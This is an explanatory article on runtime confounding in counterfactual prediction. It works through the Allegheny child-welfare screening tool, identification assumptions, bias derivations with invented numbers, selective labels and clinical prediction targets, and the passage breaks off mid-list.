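# Runtime confounding: predicting outcomes under a decision when some decision-relevant features are unavailable at prediction time

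## The setting: full records for training, fewer features in use

Runtime confounding is a problem in statistical prediction that arises when an organisation trains a model on full records of past decisions and their results, but has to run it on less information than the people who made those decisions had. If the missing information influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, a model trained without it will mispredict what follows from a decision. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) named and formally defined the problem in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. Their main real-world example is a child-welfare hotline.

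Staff at the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls from people who suspect child abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). They use what the caller says and the county's administrative records on the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes these records as hundreds of data elements, including demographics, earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. Staff can't systematically take in that much information for every call, so since August 2016 the county has used a risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to condense the records into a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a supervisor makes the decision after weighing the score alongside the details of the call and the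 call screener's recommendation.

The county records the call, but Coston and colleagues explain that the software handling the cases cannot run speech or language models on it in real time, so the model that produces the score cannot use it. Yet the call matters a great deal to the decision. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the methodology report by the tool's developers, found that screeners had often relied heavily on the nature of the allegation. The gravity of the allegation presumably also helps predict what will happen to the child, so the call is related to both the decision and the outcome.

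Version 1 of the real tool, in use until November 2018, left out allegations, while Version 2 added them as predictor fields. The example therefore fits Version 1 better, though Version 2 still lacks whatever the caller said that no field captures. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes another tool that, like Version 1, takes no input from the current allegation, in this case because the text of incoming referrals never reaches the state's servers. The team hears the full narrative read aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looks up the score.

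### Why a feature is missing at prediction time

In the hotline call, the information exists but does not reach the model in usable form before someone has to decide. Cost can also make information unavailable at prediction time. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals, where a training set may hold detailed patient histories while the doctor at the point of care has only a few measurements.

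Other features, such as race, are available at prediction time but off limits. Coston and colleagues worry that call workers may have relied on race implicitly, in which case it shaped the historical decisions, even though an agency could not permissibly use it in a model. (Allegheny County does leave race out, but the reason it gives is that including race did not improve accuracy.) The statistical problem is the same whatever the reason for leaving a feature out. However, the remedies all need the feature in the training data, so they can still be applied if a rule forbids using race in the deployed model, but not if it forbids recording race at all.

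Finally, an organisation may leave out a feature because it wants a simple model. Coston and colleagues imagine a university that offers some students personalised case management and insists on an interpretable tool for choosing them. What a student tells an adviser probably affects both the adviser's recommendation and the student's chance of graduating. But using that information would require a language model, which people can't inspect the way they can a short formula, so the university might use only structured data such as grades.

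### Potential outcomes and notation

Coston and colleagues use the potential outcomes framework from causal inference to define what the model should predict. Before the county decides, each referral has two potential outcomes, one if the county investigates and one if it does not. The county then observes only the outcome under the decision it makes. Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records when they built Version 2, each pairing a child with a referral, and staff had screened in 45,801 of them. For the other 36,410, even complete records could not show what would have followed an investigation.

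| Symbol | Meaning | In the hotline study by Coston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Runtime features: what the deployed model may use | Historical administrative data |
| $Z$ | Withheld features: in the training data, missing at prediction time | Race, and the allegations in the call |
| $A$ | The decision that someone actually took | Screened in or screened out |
| $Y$ | The outcome that followed | Whether the family was offered services |
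| $Y^a$ | Potential outcome: what would follow if the decision were $a$ | Whether the family would be offered services if screened in |

Three functions of these quantities do most of the work from here on. The *outcome regression* is the average outcome under decision $a$ among cases with the same full record:

$$\mu(v,z) = E[Y^a \mid V=v, Z=z].$$

The *propensity* is the probability that past decision-makers chose $a$ for such a case:

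$$\pi(v,z) = P(A=a \mid V=v, Z=z).$$

And the *counterfactual target*, the thing the deployed model should output, is the average outcome under $a$ among all cases that look alike on the runtime features:

$$\nu(v) = E[Y^a \mid V=v].$$

Some invented numbers may help. Take 200 referrals with identical administrative histories, so that they all share one value of $v$. In 50 of them the caller makes a grave allegation and in 150 a milder one. Investigation would lead to services for 60% of the grave cases and 20% of the mild ones, which are the two values of $\mu$. Staff investigate 90% of the grave cases and 30% of the mild ones, which are the two values of $\pi$. Without access to the call, the best the model can do for a family with this history is the average over all 200: 30 families from the first group plus 30 from the second, or $\nu(v) = 0.30$. (Among the 90 families that staff actually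 investigated the figure is 0.40, and that is what a model would learn from those families' administrative histories alone.)

A prediction of 0.30 is too low for some families in the group, whose true figure is 0.60, and too high for the rest, whose true figure is 0.20. No method can eliminate the error caused by withholding $Z$, so the aim is only a prediction that is right on average for the group.

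### The formal definition

Coston and colleagues define the task as estimating $\nu(v)$ from independent training records of $(V, Z, A, Y)$. They assume two conditions that characterise this setting and two that causal inference almost always needs.

*Training ignorability* is the assumption that, among cases with the same full record, the past decision was independent of the potential outcome:

$$Y^a \perp A \mid V, Z.$$

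In other words, the assumption is that the decision-makers knew nothing relevant that the records lack. No one can check this from the data, as Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, where they make the same assumption for the same hotline. They argue that it is reasonable there because the records capture most of the information screeners use. Their data hold more than 1,000 features per call, including the type of allegation and the worker's own ratings of risk and danger. The argument is decent, but records that capture most of this information could still omit something relevant.

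The second condition, *runtime confounding* proper, is that the independence breaks down once $Z$ is gone:

$$Y^a \not\perp A \mid V.$$

Coston and colleagues treat this as equivalent to the withheld features being related, given $V$, to both the decision and the potential outcome. Under training ignorability, confounding does require both links, but both links can exist without confounding. Suppose $Z$ has two unrelated parts, such as the workload of the screener on duty, which affects only the decision, and a medical detail that no screener looked at, which affects only the outcome. Then $Z$ is related to both the decision and the outcome, but there is no confounding. So showing that the withheld features predict decisions, and separately that they predict outcomes, does not quite establish confounding, because the same information has to predict both.

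*Consistency* means that the observed outcome of a case that received decision $a$ is its potential outcome under $a$, so $Y = Y^a$. This fails if the decision in one case changes the outcome in another. For the hotline, Coston, Mishler and colleagues think it unlikely that investigating one family affects another, and they avoid the problem within families by giving all the children in a family the same decision.

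*Positivity* is the assumption that every kind of case in the full records had some real chance of receiving the decision. Formally, there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that $\pi(V,Z) \ge \epsilon$ with probability one. Pennsylvania law shows how this can hold for one decision and fail for the other. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county must investigate every referral that alleges abuse, while staff have discretion over referrals for neglect, truancy or parental drug use, which were about 82% of the total after the tool was introduced. The abuse referrals satisfy positivity for the decision "investigate". For the decision "do not investigate", their propensity is zero, so the records contain nothing from which to learn what would happen to such a child without an investigation. Coston, Mishler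 and colleagues suggest dropping cases like these. This loses little, because a risk score isn't needed when the decision is already certain.

The county's figures for discretionary referrals look encouraging for positivity but don't establish it. Even the referrals with the lowest scores had about a 30% chance of investigation in the tool's first full year. However, positivity must hold given the full record, not just the score, and staff could have investigated 30% of a group while never screening in referrals with some combination of history and allegation.

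Together, the conditions turn a quantity about hypothetical outcomes into one that the training data can supply:

$$\nu(v) = E\big[\,E[Y^a \mid V, Z]\,\big|\, V=v\big] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid V, Z, A=a]\,\big|\, V=v\big].$$

The first equality splits an average into subgroup averages and is always true. The second uses training ignorability to restrict the average to cases that received $a$, then consistency to replace $Y^a$ with the recorded $Y$. Positivity ensures that such cases exist. In the invented example, the 60% and 20% come from the families that staff investigated, and the weights of 50 and 150 come from all 200 referrals.

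### Why predict one outcome and not the difference

Much of causal inference is about treatment effects, the difference between outcomes under two decisions. The target $\nu$ is instead the outcome under a single decision, and Coston and colleagues defend this choice with two cases.

Suppose a doctor is considering an invasive operation that would raise one patient's chance of recovery from 85% to 95% and another's from 30% to 40%. The effect is ten points for both, but many doctors would advise the first patient against the operation and the second to have it. They couldn't make that distinction from the effect alone. Similarly, a bank considering a loan wants to know whether the chance of default is small enough under terms it can offer, not how much the applicant's behaviour would change under different terms. Barnatchez and colleagues argue that someone choosing between a cheap treatment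 and an expensive one may also be content with the cheap one as long as its predicted outcome clears some minimum, even if the expensive one would do better.

The argument has limits. Coston, Mishler and colleagues distinguish decisions that target the *riskiest* cases from decisions that target the most *responsive* ones. Child-welfare screening is the first kind, because the agency must respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger. A programme with 100 places and a mandate to do as much good as possible is the second kind, and there the treatment effect is the right quantity to estimate. Coston and colleagues also concede that treatment effects can be learned under weaker assumptions than potential outcomes require. The stronger assumptions give more flexibility, because you can calculate the treatment effect from $\nu$ for both decisions, but you can't recover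 the two values of $\nu$ from the treatment effect alone.

### Where the formulation came from

The runtime confounding paper builds directly on work that Coston, Mishler and colleagues published earlier in 2020, and three of that work's four authors also wrote the later paper. The earlier work argued that developers train risk tools to predict outcomes under whatever decisions people made in the past, while users want to know what will happen under the decision they are now considering. If investigations protect children, the kinds of families that staff usually investigated will look safe in the data, and a tool trained on that data will rate them as low risk. Coston, Mishler and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome under one fixed decision, using the entire record, including the call. The later paper predicts the same outcome but splits the record into $V$, which is available at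 prediction time, and $Z$, which is available only for training.

Medical statisticians had arrived at the same problem separately. Boyer (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, gives the example of heart-disease risk in people who take no statins, which a doctor would want to know before prescribing one. An older tool for this problem is the marginal structural model, which James Robins and others developed for epidemiology around 2000. It describes the average potential outcome given only *some* of the baseline covariates, after adjusting for all the confounders, which is very nearly the definition of $\nu$. These models usually assume a simple form for that average. In an example from *Adaptive Sparsening and Smoothing of the Treatment Model for Longitudinal Causal Inference*, the average is the sum of a constant, a multiple of one covariate, and a multiple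 of the number of times the patient received treatment. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* brought such models into clinical risk prediction. Coston and colleagues describe their own setting as a marginal structural model for a yes-or-no treatment, with no assumed form and a large set of covariates in $V$. They focus on prediction error, whereas earlier researchers mostly wanted interpretable coefficients and confidence intervals.

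Some earlier machine learning methods also use extra features in training but not at prediction time. Learning using privileged information does this to improve accuracy, and disparate learning processes do it with a protected attribute, such as race, to meet a fairness criterion. Coston and colleagues point out that neither accounts for how the extra features affected the decisions behind the recorded outcomes, so the predictions of both remain confounded.

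Some later papers also use the term. Barnatchez and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with formalising the problem and extend it to prediction intervals. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, extend it to sequences of decisions. Notation varies across papers. Both of these write $U$ for the withheld features, but $X$ stands for the full record in the first and for the runtime features alone in the second.

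## Why training on the permitted features alone gives wrong predictions

In the invented example of 200 referrals, a model trained on the administrative histories of the investigated families would predict 40% instead of the correct 30%, and adding more families to the data wouldn't correct the error.

Coston and colleagues call the procedure behind this error *treatment-conditional regression*. A developer takes the past cases that received decision $a$, drops the withheld features, and fits the outcome on the features that remain. This estimates

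$$\omega(v) = E[Y \mid A=a, V=v].$$

Coston, Mishler and colleagues trained their own model for the hotline only on cases that received the decision of interest. This works if the model can use everything that drove the decision. Within each value of $v$, the cases that received $a$ are then a fair sample of all the cases, so $\omega(v) = \nu(v)$. But Barnatchez and colleagues point out that a developer who drops the withheld features before training implicitly assumes that past decisions were independent of the potential outcomes given the runtime features alone. That assumption is false by definition under runtime confounding.

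### Deriving the bias

The size of the error follows from writing $\omega$ and $\nu$ as averages of the same function. First split $\omega(v)$ according to the value of the withheld features:

$$\omega(v) = E\big[\,E[Y \mid A=a, V, Z]\,\big|\, A=a, V=v\big].$$

By training ignorability and consistency, the inner expectation is the outcome regression $\mu(V,Z)$. Writing the outer one as an integral gives

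$$\omega(v) = \int \mu(v,z)\; p(z \mid V=v, A=a)\, dz.$$

The target is also an average of $\mu$, but over everyone in the group:

$$\nu(v) = \int \mu(v,z)\; p(z \mid V=v)\, dz.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the *confounding bias*:

$$b(v) = \omega(v) - \nu(v) = \int \big[\,p(z \mid A=a, V=v) - p(z \mid V=v)\,\big]\,\mu(v,z)\, dz.$$

The two averages differ only in their weights. Grave allegations make up 25% of the 200 referrals but 50% of the 90 that staff investigated, so the bias is $0.60 \times (0.50 - 0.25) + 0.20 \times (0.50 - 0.75) = 0.10$, which is the gap between 40% and 30%.

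A second form of the same expression makes the direction easier to see. By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid V=v, A=a)$ equals $\pi(v,z)\,p(z \mid V=v)$ divided by $P(A=a \mid V=v)$, and that denominator is just the average of $\pi$ over the group. Substituting this into the integral gives

$$b(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu(V,Z),\, \pi(V,Z) \mid V=v\big)}{P(A=a \mid V=v)}.$$

The bias is positive if past decision-makers tended to choose $a$ for the cases with higher average outcomes under $a$, and negative if they tended to avoid it for those cases.

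A tempting fix is to fill in the missing $Z$ at prediction time with a guess based on $V$. Coston and colleagues note that this does nothing for treatment-conditional regression, because a guess computed from $V$ contains no information that $V$ lacks. The regression on $V$ and the guess is still $\omega(v)$. (The two-stage methods, which come later, use the recorded $Z$ during training instead.)

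### Why the usual practice underestimates risk without intervention

Suppose an agency wants to know how likely harm is if it does nothing. Write $A=0$ for no intervention, $A=1$ for intervention, and $Y^0=1$ if harm would follow from doing nothing. In most risk assessment settings, staff intervene more often in the cases that really are riskier. The proof by Coston and colleagues takes this as its starting assumption, which is the same as saying that staff leave the riskier cases alone less often:

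$$P(A=0 \mid V, Y^0=1) < P(A=0 \mid V, Y^0=0).$$

The overall chance of no intervention, $P(A=0 \mid V)$, is a weighted average of the two sides. As long as some cases in the group would come to harm, it must be smaller than the right-hand side:

$$P(A=0 \mid V, Y^0=0) > P(A=0 \mid V).$$

Bayes' rule then turns this into a statement about outcomes:

$$P(Y^0=0 \mid V, A=0) = P(Y^0=0 \mid V)\,\frac{P(A=0 \mid V, Y^0=0)}{P(A=0 \mid V)} > P(Y^0=0 \mid V).$$

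Bad outcomes are less common among the cases that staff left alone than they would be if staff left everyone alone. So $E[Y^0 \mid V, A=0] < E[Y^0 \mid V]$, and a model trained to predict the first quantity underestimates the second. The underestimate is larger when staff were better at spotting danger from information the model lacks.

### An invented example with two decisions

The error can also invalidate a comparison between decisions. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 referrals have the same administrative history $v$, and the withheld feature $Z$ is equally likely to be 1 (a serious allegation) or 0 (a milder one).

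| | $Z=0$ | $Z=1$ | True average | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm if screened out | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Risk of harm if investigated | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.176 |
| Chance that staff screen out | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |

Staff screen out 400 of the mild cases and 100 of the grave ones. Harm follows in 40 of these mild cases and 50 of these grave ones, a rate of 90/500, or 0.18. Staff investigate the other 100 mild cases and 400 grave ones. Harm follows in 8 of these mild cases and 80 of these grave ones, a rate of 88/500, or 0.176.

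Screening out all 1,000 families would lead to harm in 300 cases, and investigating all of them would lead to harm in 140, so investigation cuts the risk by 16 percentage points. The usual practice puts the reduction at only 0.4 points, which makes investigation look useless. It underestimates the risk of screening out because staff mostly screened out mild cases, and it overestimates the risk of investigation because staff mostly investigated serious ones.

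The first error causes harm even if nobody compares the two decisions. An agency that investigates whenever the predicted risk without investigation exceeds 0.25 would not investigate this group, although the group's true average risk without investigation is 0.30.

The error is hard to notice because 0.18 is accurate for the families that staff screened out. If the developer sets aside some of those families to test the model, the model will pass.

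### Selective labels

The formula for $b(v)$ involves outcomes under only one decision, so the bias can arise even if the decision has no effect, as Coston and colleagues emphasise. If investigation had no effect in the example above, the risk would be 0.10 or 0.50 under either decision. The usual practice would still give 0.18 for screening out and would now give 0.42 for investigating, so investigation would seem to more than double the risk.

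The same bias can arise when one of the decisions produces no outcome to record. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this kind of data its name, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) connects the statistical difficulty to earlier econometric work on selectively observed data by Heckman in 1979 and Manski in 1989. The problem is also common in medicine. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives the example of conditions that are found only in patients whom doctors send for testing. In the neurological prognosis case study in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced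 Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome.

Selective labels don't always produce confounding. Suppose a bank's approvals depend only on the application form and chance, and the model can use the whole form. Approved applicants will be safer than applicants in general, but among people with identical forms, approval carries no further information about repayment. Then $\omega(v) = \nu(v)$, and treatment-conditional regression estimates the right quantity. Ulichney and Coston assume this kind of selection and address the problem that a model's average accuracy on approved applicants may still differ from its accuracy on everyone.

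Now suppose loan officers also interview each applicant, and the bank keeps the notes but can't feed them to the model. Approved applicants will tend to be safer than rejected applicants with the same form, so the model will underestimate the risk of default. This is runtime confounding, with "approve" as the decision $a$.

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which factors that no one recorded influenced both decision and outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, also mentions "intangibles" that human decision-makers may use without recording them. Treatment-conditional regression goes wrong in the same way whether the interview notes are missing only from the model or from the bank's files as well. A developer can use the methods for runtime confounding to correct the error if the notes are on file, but not if they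 were never written down, because training ignorability then fails. For that harder case, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, which uses differences in leniency among decision-makers to compare a model's performance with theirs. Contraction helps evaluate a model but doesn't supply the corrected prediction $\nu(v)$.

D'Amour also describes an asymmetry he saw while consulting for a microlending company as a graduate student. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer approved someone the model would have rejected, but there was no data when the officer rejected someone the model would have approved, because no loan was made. This makes runtime confounding hard to catch by testing on past loans, since a model that underestimates default will tend to approve too many people whom officers turned down, and those people have no repayment record.

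Positivity is also often doubtful in these settings. If every loan officer rejects a certain kind of applicant, the records contain no outcomes for those applicants, and recovering the interview notes wouldn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests augmenting the training data so that a model can learn what the experts seem to know. This is sensible if the experts agree because of their expertise, but if they agree because of a shared prejudice, the model will learn that instead.

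### When the bias is small

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$|b(v)| \le \frac{\mathrm{SD}\big(\mu(V,Z) \mid V=v\big)\;\mathrm{SD}\big(\pi(V,Z) \mid V=v\big)}{P(A=a \mid V=v)}.$$

If the runtime features nearly determine the withheld ones, both standard deviations are close to zero, because neither function can vary much once the runtime features are fixed. For example, if administrative history almost always revealed how grave the allegation was, leaving out the call would do little harm to the predictions. Coston and colleagues make the same point about perfect correlation between $V$ and $Z$. They suggest that a negative correlation may make the problem worse in their simulated data, but a correlation of exactly −1 would also remove the confounding, because $V$ would again determine $Z$.

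The bias is also small if $Z$ has little effect on the average outcome, or little effect on the decision relative to how common the decision is. If staff screened out 16% of mild cases and 4% of grave ones, instead of 80% and 20%, the propensities would differ by only 12 percentage points rather than 60. But four-fifths of the screened-out families would still be mild cases, and the usual practice would still give a prediction of 0.18.

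Yet another way to write the bias is as the share of the group that did *not* receive $a$, multiplied by the difference in average $Y^a$ between those who did and those who did not:

$$b(v) = P(A \ne a \mid V=v)\,\big(\omega(v) - E[Y^a \mid V=v, A \ne a]\big).$$

If a bank approves 95% of applicants who gave the same answers on the form, the bias in the predicted chance of default for that group is at most five percentage points, no matter how well the officers chose which 5% to reject.

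Coston and colleagues state that the bias can't be exactly zero under runtime confounding. They argue that if it were zero, so that $\omega(v) = \nu(v)$, then $Y^a$ and $A$ would be independent given $V=v$, which contradicts the definition of runtime confounding. This proof works for yes-or-no outcomes, where the average determines the whole distribution. For other outcomes it needs a qualification, because two groups can have the same average but different distributions.

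Suppose the outcome is the number of later referrals. Families with $Z=0$ always have exactly one, while families with $Z=1$ have none or two with equal chance. The average is one in both cases, so $\mu(v,z)$ doesn't vary with $z$ and the bias is zero however staff made their decisions. But if staff screen out one kind of family more often than the other, the decision is still related to the potential outcome, and so the problem still meets the definition of runtime confounding. A model of the average would be fine here, while a model of the chance of two or more referrals would not. (Even for yes-or-no outcomes, confounding may be present for some values of $v$ and absent for others, so the bias need not be non-zero everywhere.)

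### Why more data does not fix it

Let $\hat\nu(v)$ be the prediction from a treatment-conditional regression. It can miss the target because the model estimates $\omega$ imperfectly, and because $\omega$ is the wrong quantity. Coston and colleagues separate the two by adding and subtracting $\omega(v)$ inside the squared error, then using the fact that $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$:

$$E\big[(\nu(v) - \hat\nu(v))^2\big] \;\le\; 2\,E\big[(\omega(v) - \hat\nu(v))^2\big] + 2\,b(v)^2.$$

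The first term is estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second term doesn't depend on the sample size. If $\hat\nu(v)$ equals $\omega(v)$ on average, the factors of two disappear and the total is exactly the estimation error plus $b(v)^2$.

In the example with two decisions, the bias for screening out is −0.12, so $b(v)^2 = 0.0144$. Suppose the model reports the proportion of the $n$ screened-out families in the group that came to harm. Its estimation error is $0.18 \times 0.82 / n$, which is about the same as the squared bias when $n = 10$. When $n = 500$, the squared bias is almost 50 times as large as the estimation error, so nearly all the remaining error comes from estimating the wrong quantity.

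Real models have to estimate $\omega$ across many features at once, so it can take much more data to make the estimation error small. If confounding is weak and data are scarce, treatment-conditional regression may even predict better than methods that target the right quantity, because those methods require more intermediate estimates. This happened in some of the simulations by Coston and colleagues.

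## Which prediction targets remain well defined

The 0.18 that treatment-conditional regression gives for screened-out families is the correct rate of harm among the families that staff chose to leave alone. It is wrong only as a prediction of the rate if staff left the whole group alone. A developer can predict several such quantities, which differ in what is needed to estimate them and in how long the estimates stay accurate.

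Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. An identified quantity can still be useless to a deployed model if it depends on an input the model lacks.

The earlier example gives a figure for each target. Half of the 1,000 referrals involve serious allegations, and staff screen out 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the serious ones.

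### Forecasts that assume past practice

The simplest target is $E[Y \mid V=v]$, the average outcome under the mix of decisions people have been making. In the example, 90 screened-out families and 88 investigated families come to harm, so the average is 0.178. Estimating it requires an outcome for every case, but no causal assumptions or withheld features. A bank, for example, lacks outcomes for the applicants it rejected. An agency could use this target to plan next year's caseload, but it is little help in deciding whether to investigate, because it combines the results of both decisions.

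The forecast also goes out of date when the mix of decisions changes. Suppose staff become more cautious and halve the share of families they screen out, to 40% of mild cases and 10% of serious ones. Harm falls from 178 families to 159, so the old forecast is too high.

The target of treatment-conditional regression, $\omega(v) = E[Y \mid A=a, V=v]$, is unaffected by that change. Four-fifths of the screened-out families are still mild cases, so the rate of harm among them is still 0.18. But if a shortage of investigators leads staff to screen out 90% of the mild cases and 60% of the serious ones, harm follows in 195 of the 750 screened-out families, a rate of 0.26.

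So $\omega$ is a valid forecast as long as informed people keep choosing between cases as they did before. A county could reasonably use it to decide how many screened-out families to check on later, since by then staff have heard the call and acted on it. But if staff use the forecast to make the decision, and trust low scores enough to screen out serious cases they would once have investigated, the scores become too low.

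### Outcomes under a fixed decision

The counterfactual target $\nu(v) = E[Y^a \mid V=v]$ makes no reference to past choices, although every recorded outcome followed from one. Coston and colleagues justify the earlier formula for it one line at a time:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nu(v) &= E[Y^a \mid V=v] \\
&= E\big[\,E[Y^a \mid V, Z]\,\big|\, V=v\big] \\
&= E\big[\,E[Y^a \mid V, Z, A=a]\,\big|\, V=v\big] \\
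&= E\big[\,E[Y \mid V, Z, A=a]\,\big|\, V=v\big] \\
&= \int \mu(v,z)\, p(z \mid V=v)\, dz.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition. The second is the law of iterated expectations, which needs no assumption.

The third line restricts the inner average to cases that received $a$. Training ignorability justifies this step, and positivity ensures that the restricted average is defined. The fourth line uses consistency to replace $Y^a$ with the recorded $Y$, which makes the inner average the outcome regression $\mu$. The last line writes the outer average as an integral.

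The order of the steps matters because narrowing the data to cases with $A=a$ before splitting by $Z$ gives $\omega(v)$. The outer average must cover everyone with $V=v$, including cases that received the other decision. To get the 0.30 for screening out, the county needs to know what callers alleged about the 500 investigated families, but not what happened to those families afterwards.

According to Boyer, the full record can include features that predict the outcome but played no part in the decision. It should not include a *collider*, a variable that two other variables both influence, if conditioning on it would create a new link between the decision and the potential outcome. Adding every available column to the training data therefore isn't automatically safer, and someone who knows the subject has to choose which columns to include.

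The changes in staff behaviour above would not alter $\nu(v)$, which stays at 0.30 for screening out and 0.14 for investigating. But $\nu(v)$ depends on what each decision involves. If the county began offering voluntary help to screened-out families, the 0.30 would apply only to the old practice of screening out without that help. $\nu(v)$ also depends on the mix of withheld features among cases with the same values of the features available to the model. If serious allegations rose from 50% to 70% of these cases, $\nu(v)$ for screening out would rise to 0.38.

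The outcome regression $\mu(v,z) = E[Y^a \mid V=v, Z=z]$ doesn't depend on that mix. It is also more informative, because it gives separate values for mild cases (0.10) and serious ones (0.50). It is identified under the same assumptions, as the third and fourth lines of the derivation show. But the deployed model can't evaluate it, because $z$ is unavailable at prediction time.

Filling in the most likely value of $Z$ is a poor substitute. In the first invented example, with 200 referrals, the most likely allegation was mild, so this approach would predict 0.20 for the whole group instead of the correct 0.30.

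In terms of squared error, $\nu$ is also the best that any model $f$ restricted to the runtime features can do:

$$
E\big[(Y^a - f(V))^2\big] = E\big[(Y^a - \mu(V,Z))^2\big] + E\big[(\mu(V,Z) - \nu(V))^2\big] + E\big[(\nu(V) - f(V))^2\big].
$$

The cross terms vanish because $Y^a - \mu$ has mean zero given the full record and $\mu - \nu$ has mean zero given $V$. The first term is the variation in $Y^a$ that remains even given the full record. The second is the error added by withholding $Z$, which is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for screening out in the example. Only the third depends on the model, and it is zero when $f = \nu$.

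The last target is the average effect, $E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid V=v]$, which is $0.14 - 0.30 = -0.16$ in the example. We identify it by applying the derivation once for each decision and subtracting the results, so positivity must hold for both decisions. This requirement excludes the abuse referrals that Allegheny County must investigate.

An estimate of the effect becomes wrong if either decision changes in content, while $\nu$ for one decision is unaffected by changes to the other. But the effect can be more stable when the mix of cases changes. If a serious allegation added the same amount of risk under both decisions, a rise in serious allegations would change both values of $\nu$ but not their difference. In the example, the difference would change too, because investigation cuts the risk by 2 points in mild cases and 30 points in serious ones.

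| Target | What it describes | Do the full records identify it? | Can the deployed model compute it? | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E[Y \mid V]$ | Outcomes under the past mix of decisions | Yes, if every case has a recorded outcome | Yes | A change in who receives which decision |
| $E[Y \mid A=a, V]$ | Outcomes among cases for which people chose $a$ | Yes | Yes | A change in how people choose between cases with the same $V$ |
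| $E[Y^a \mid V]$ | Outcomes if every case with these runtime features received $a$ | Yes, under training ignorability, consistency and positivity | Yes | A change in what $a$ involves, or in the mix of $Z$ given $V$ |
| $E[Y^a \mid V, Z]$ | The same, for cases with the same full record | Yes, under the same assumptions | No, because $Z$ is missing | A change in what $a$ involves |
| $E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid V]$ | The average difference between the two decisions | Yes, with positivity for both decisions | Yes | A change in what either decision involves, or in the mix of $Z$ if the effect varies with $Z$ |

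The same reasoning identifies other features of the distribution of $Y^a$ given $V$, such as its quantiles, as well as the average outcome under a decision rule that uses only $V$.

### Four ways to handle treatment in clinical predictions

Medical risk models involve the same choice of target, but a patient may start treatment at any time after the prediction. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes four strategies, adapted from a European Medicines Agency guideline for clinical trials. Its example uses 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant and 1,470 died. Let $T$ be the time until the event (here, death), $S$ the time until treatment starts (here, the transplant), and $h$ the prediction horizon.

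| Strategy | Risk that it targets | Formula | Ten-year figure for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with or without a transplant | $P(T \le h \mid V)$ | 43% |
| Composite | Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | $P(\min(T,S) \le h \mid V)$ | 95% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | $P(T \le h,\ T < S \mid V)$ | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received a transplant | $P(T^{\text{untreated}} \le h \mid V)$ | 59–62% |

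All four are legitimate answers to some question about a patient's prognosis. The right figure is 34% for a patient who asks about the chance of dying before a kidney becomes available, and about 60% for one who asks about life without any prospect of a transplant. The same four strategies would give 0.178, 0.59, 0.09 and 0.30 for the 1,000 referrals, with investigation as the treatment.

QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, uses the "ignore treatment" strategy. Its developers used data on people who weren't taking statins at the start, but ignored whether they began later. Its predictions therefore describe risk in a population where some people went on to take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that a doctor who reads the score as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may fail to treat people who should have the drug.

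The first three strategies in the table assume that doctors will treat new patients as they treated the old ones. If doctors begin to treat some subgroup more often, that subgroup's "composite" predictions become too low and its "while untreated" predictions become too high. Using these predictions to choose treatments can cause such a change, a problem van Geloven and colleagues describe as a "prediction paradox". They conclude that only the hypothetical strategy can inform the decision to start treatment.

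That strategy runs into runtime confounding. The prediction is made on the day a patient starts dialysis, but doctors decide on transplants partly from measurements taken later. Van Geloven and colleagues used three such measurements (other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, recorded every six months) to adjust for who received a transplant, but their prediction model used only age and type of dialysis.

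The four estimates of the hypothetical risk, two with this adjustment and two without, all fell between 59% and 62%. There may have been little confounding to remove. But three measurements are a limited record of whether someone is fit for surgery, and if doctors also used other information to choose healthier patients for surgery, even the adjusted estimates are probably too high.

Developers often don't say which risk they mean. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models of time to death on dialysis. The developers of five models stopped following patients at transplantation, which implicitly targets the hypothetical risk, but none of them explained this. Three models included deaths after transplantation. Another three excluded patients who later received a transplant, which is treatment-conditional regression. The developers of the remaining five did not report how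 they handled transplants.

### What a stated target has to include

To prevent this kind of ambiguity, Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, list five things that developers should specify before they build a model:

- the population and care setting in which people will use it
- the moment or moments at which they will use it
- the intervention options, and how long each one lasts
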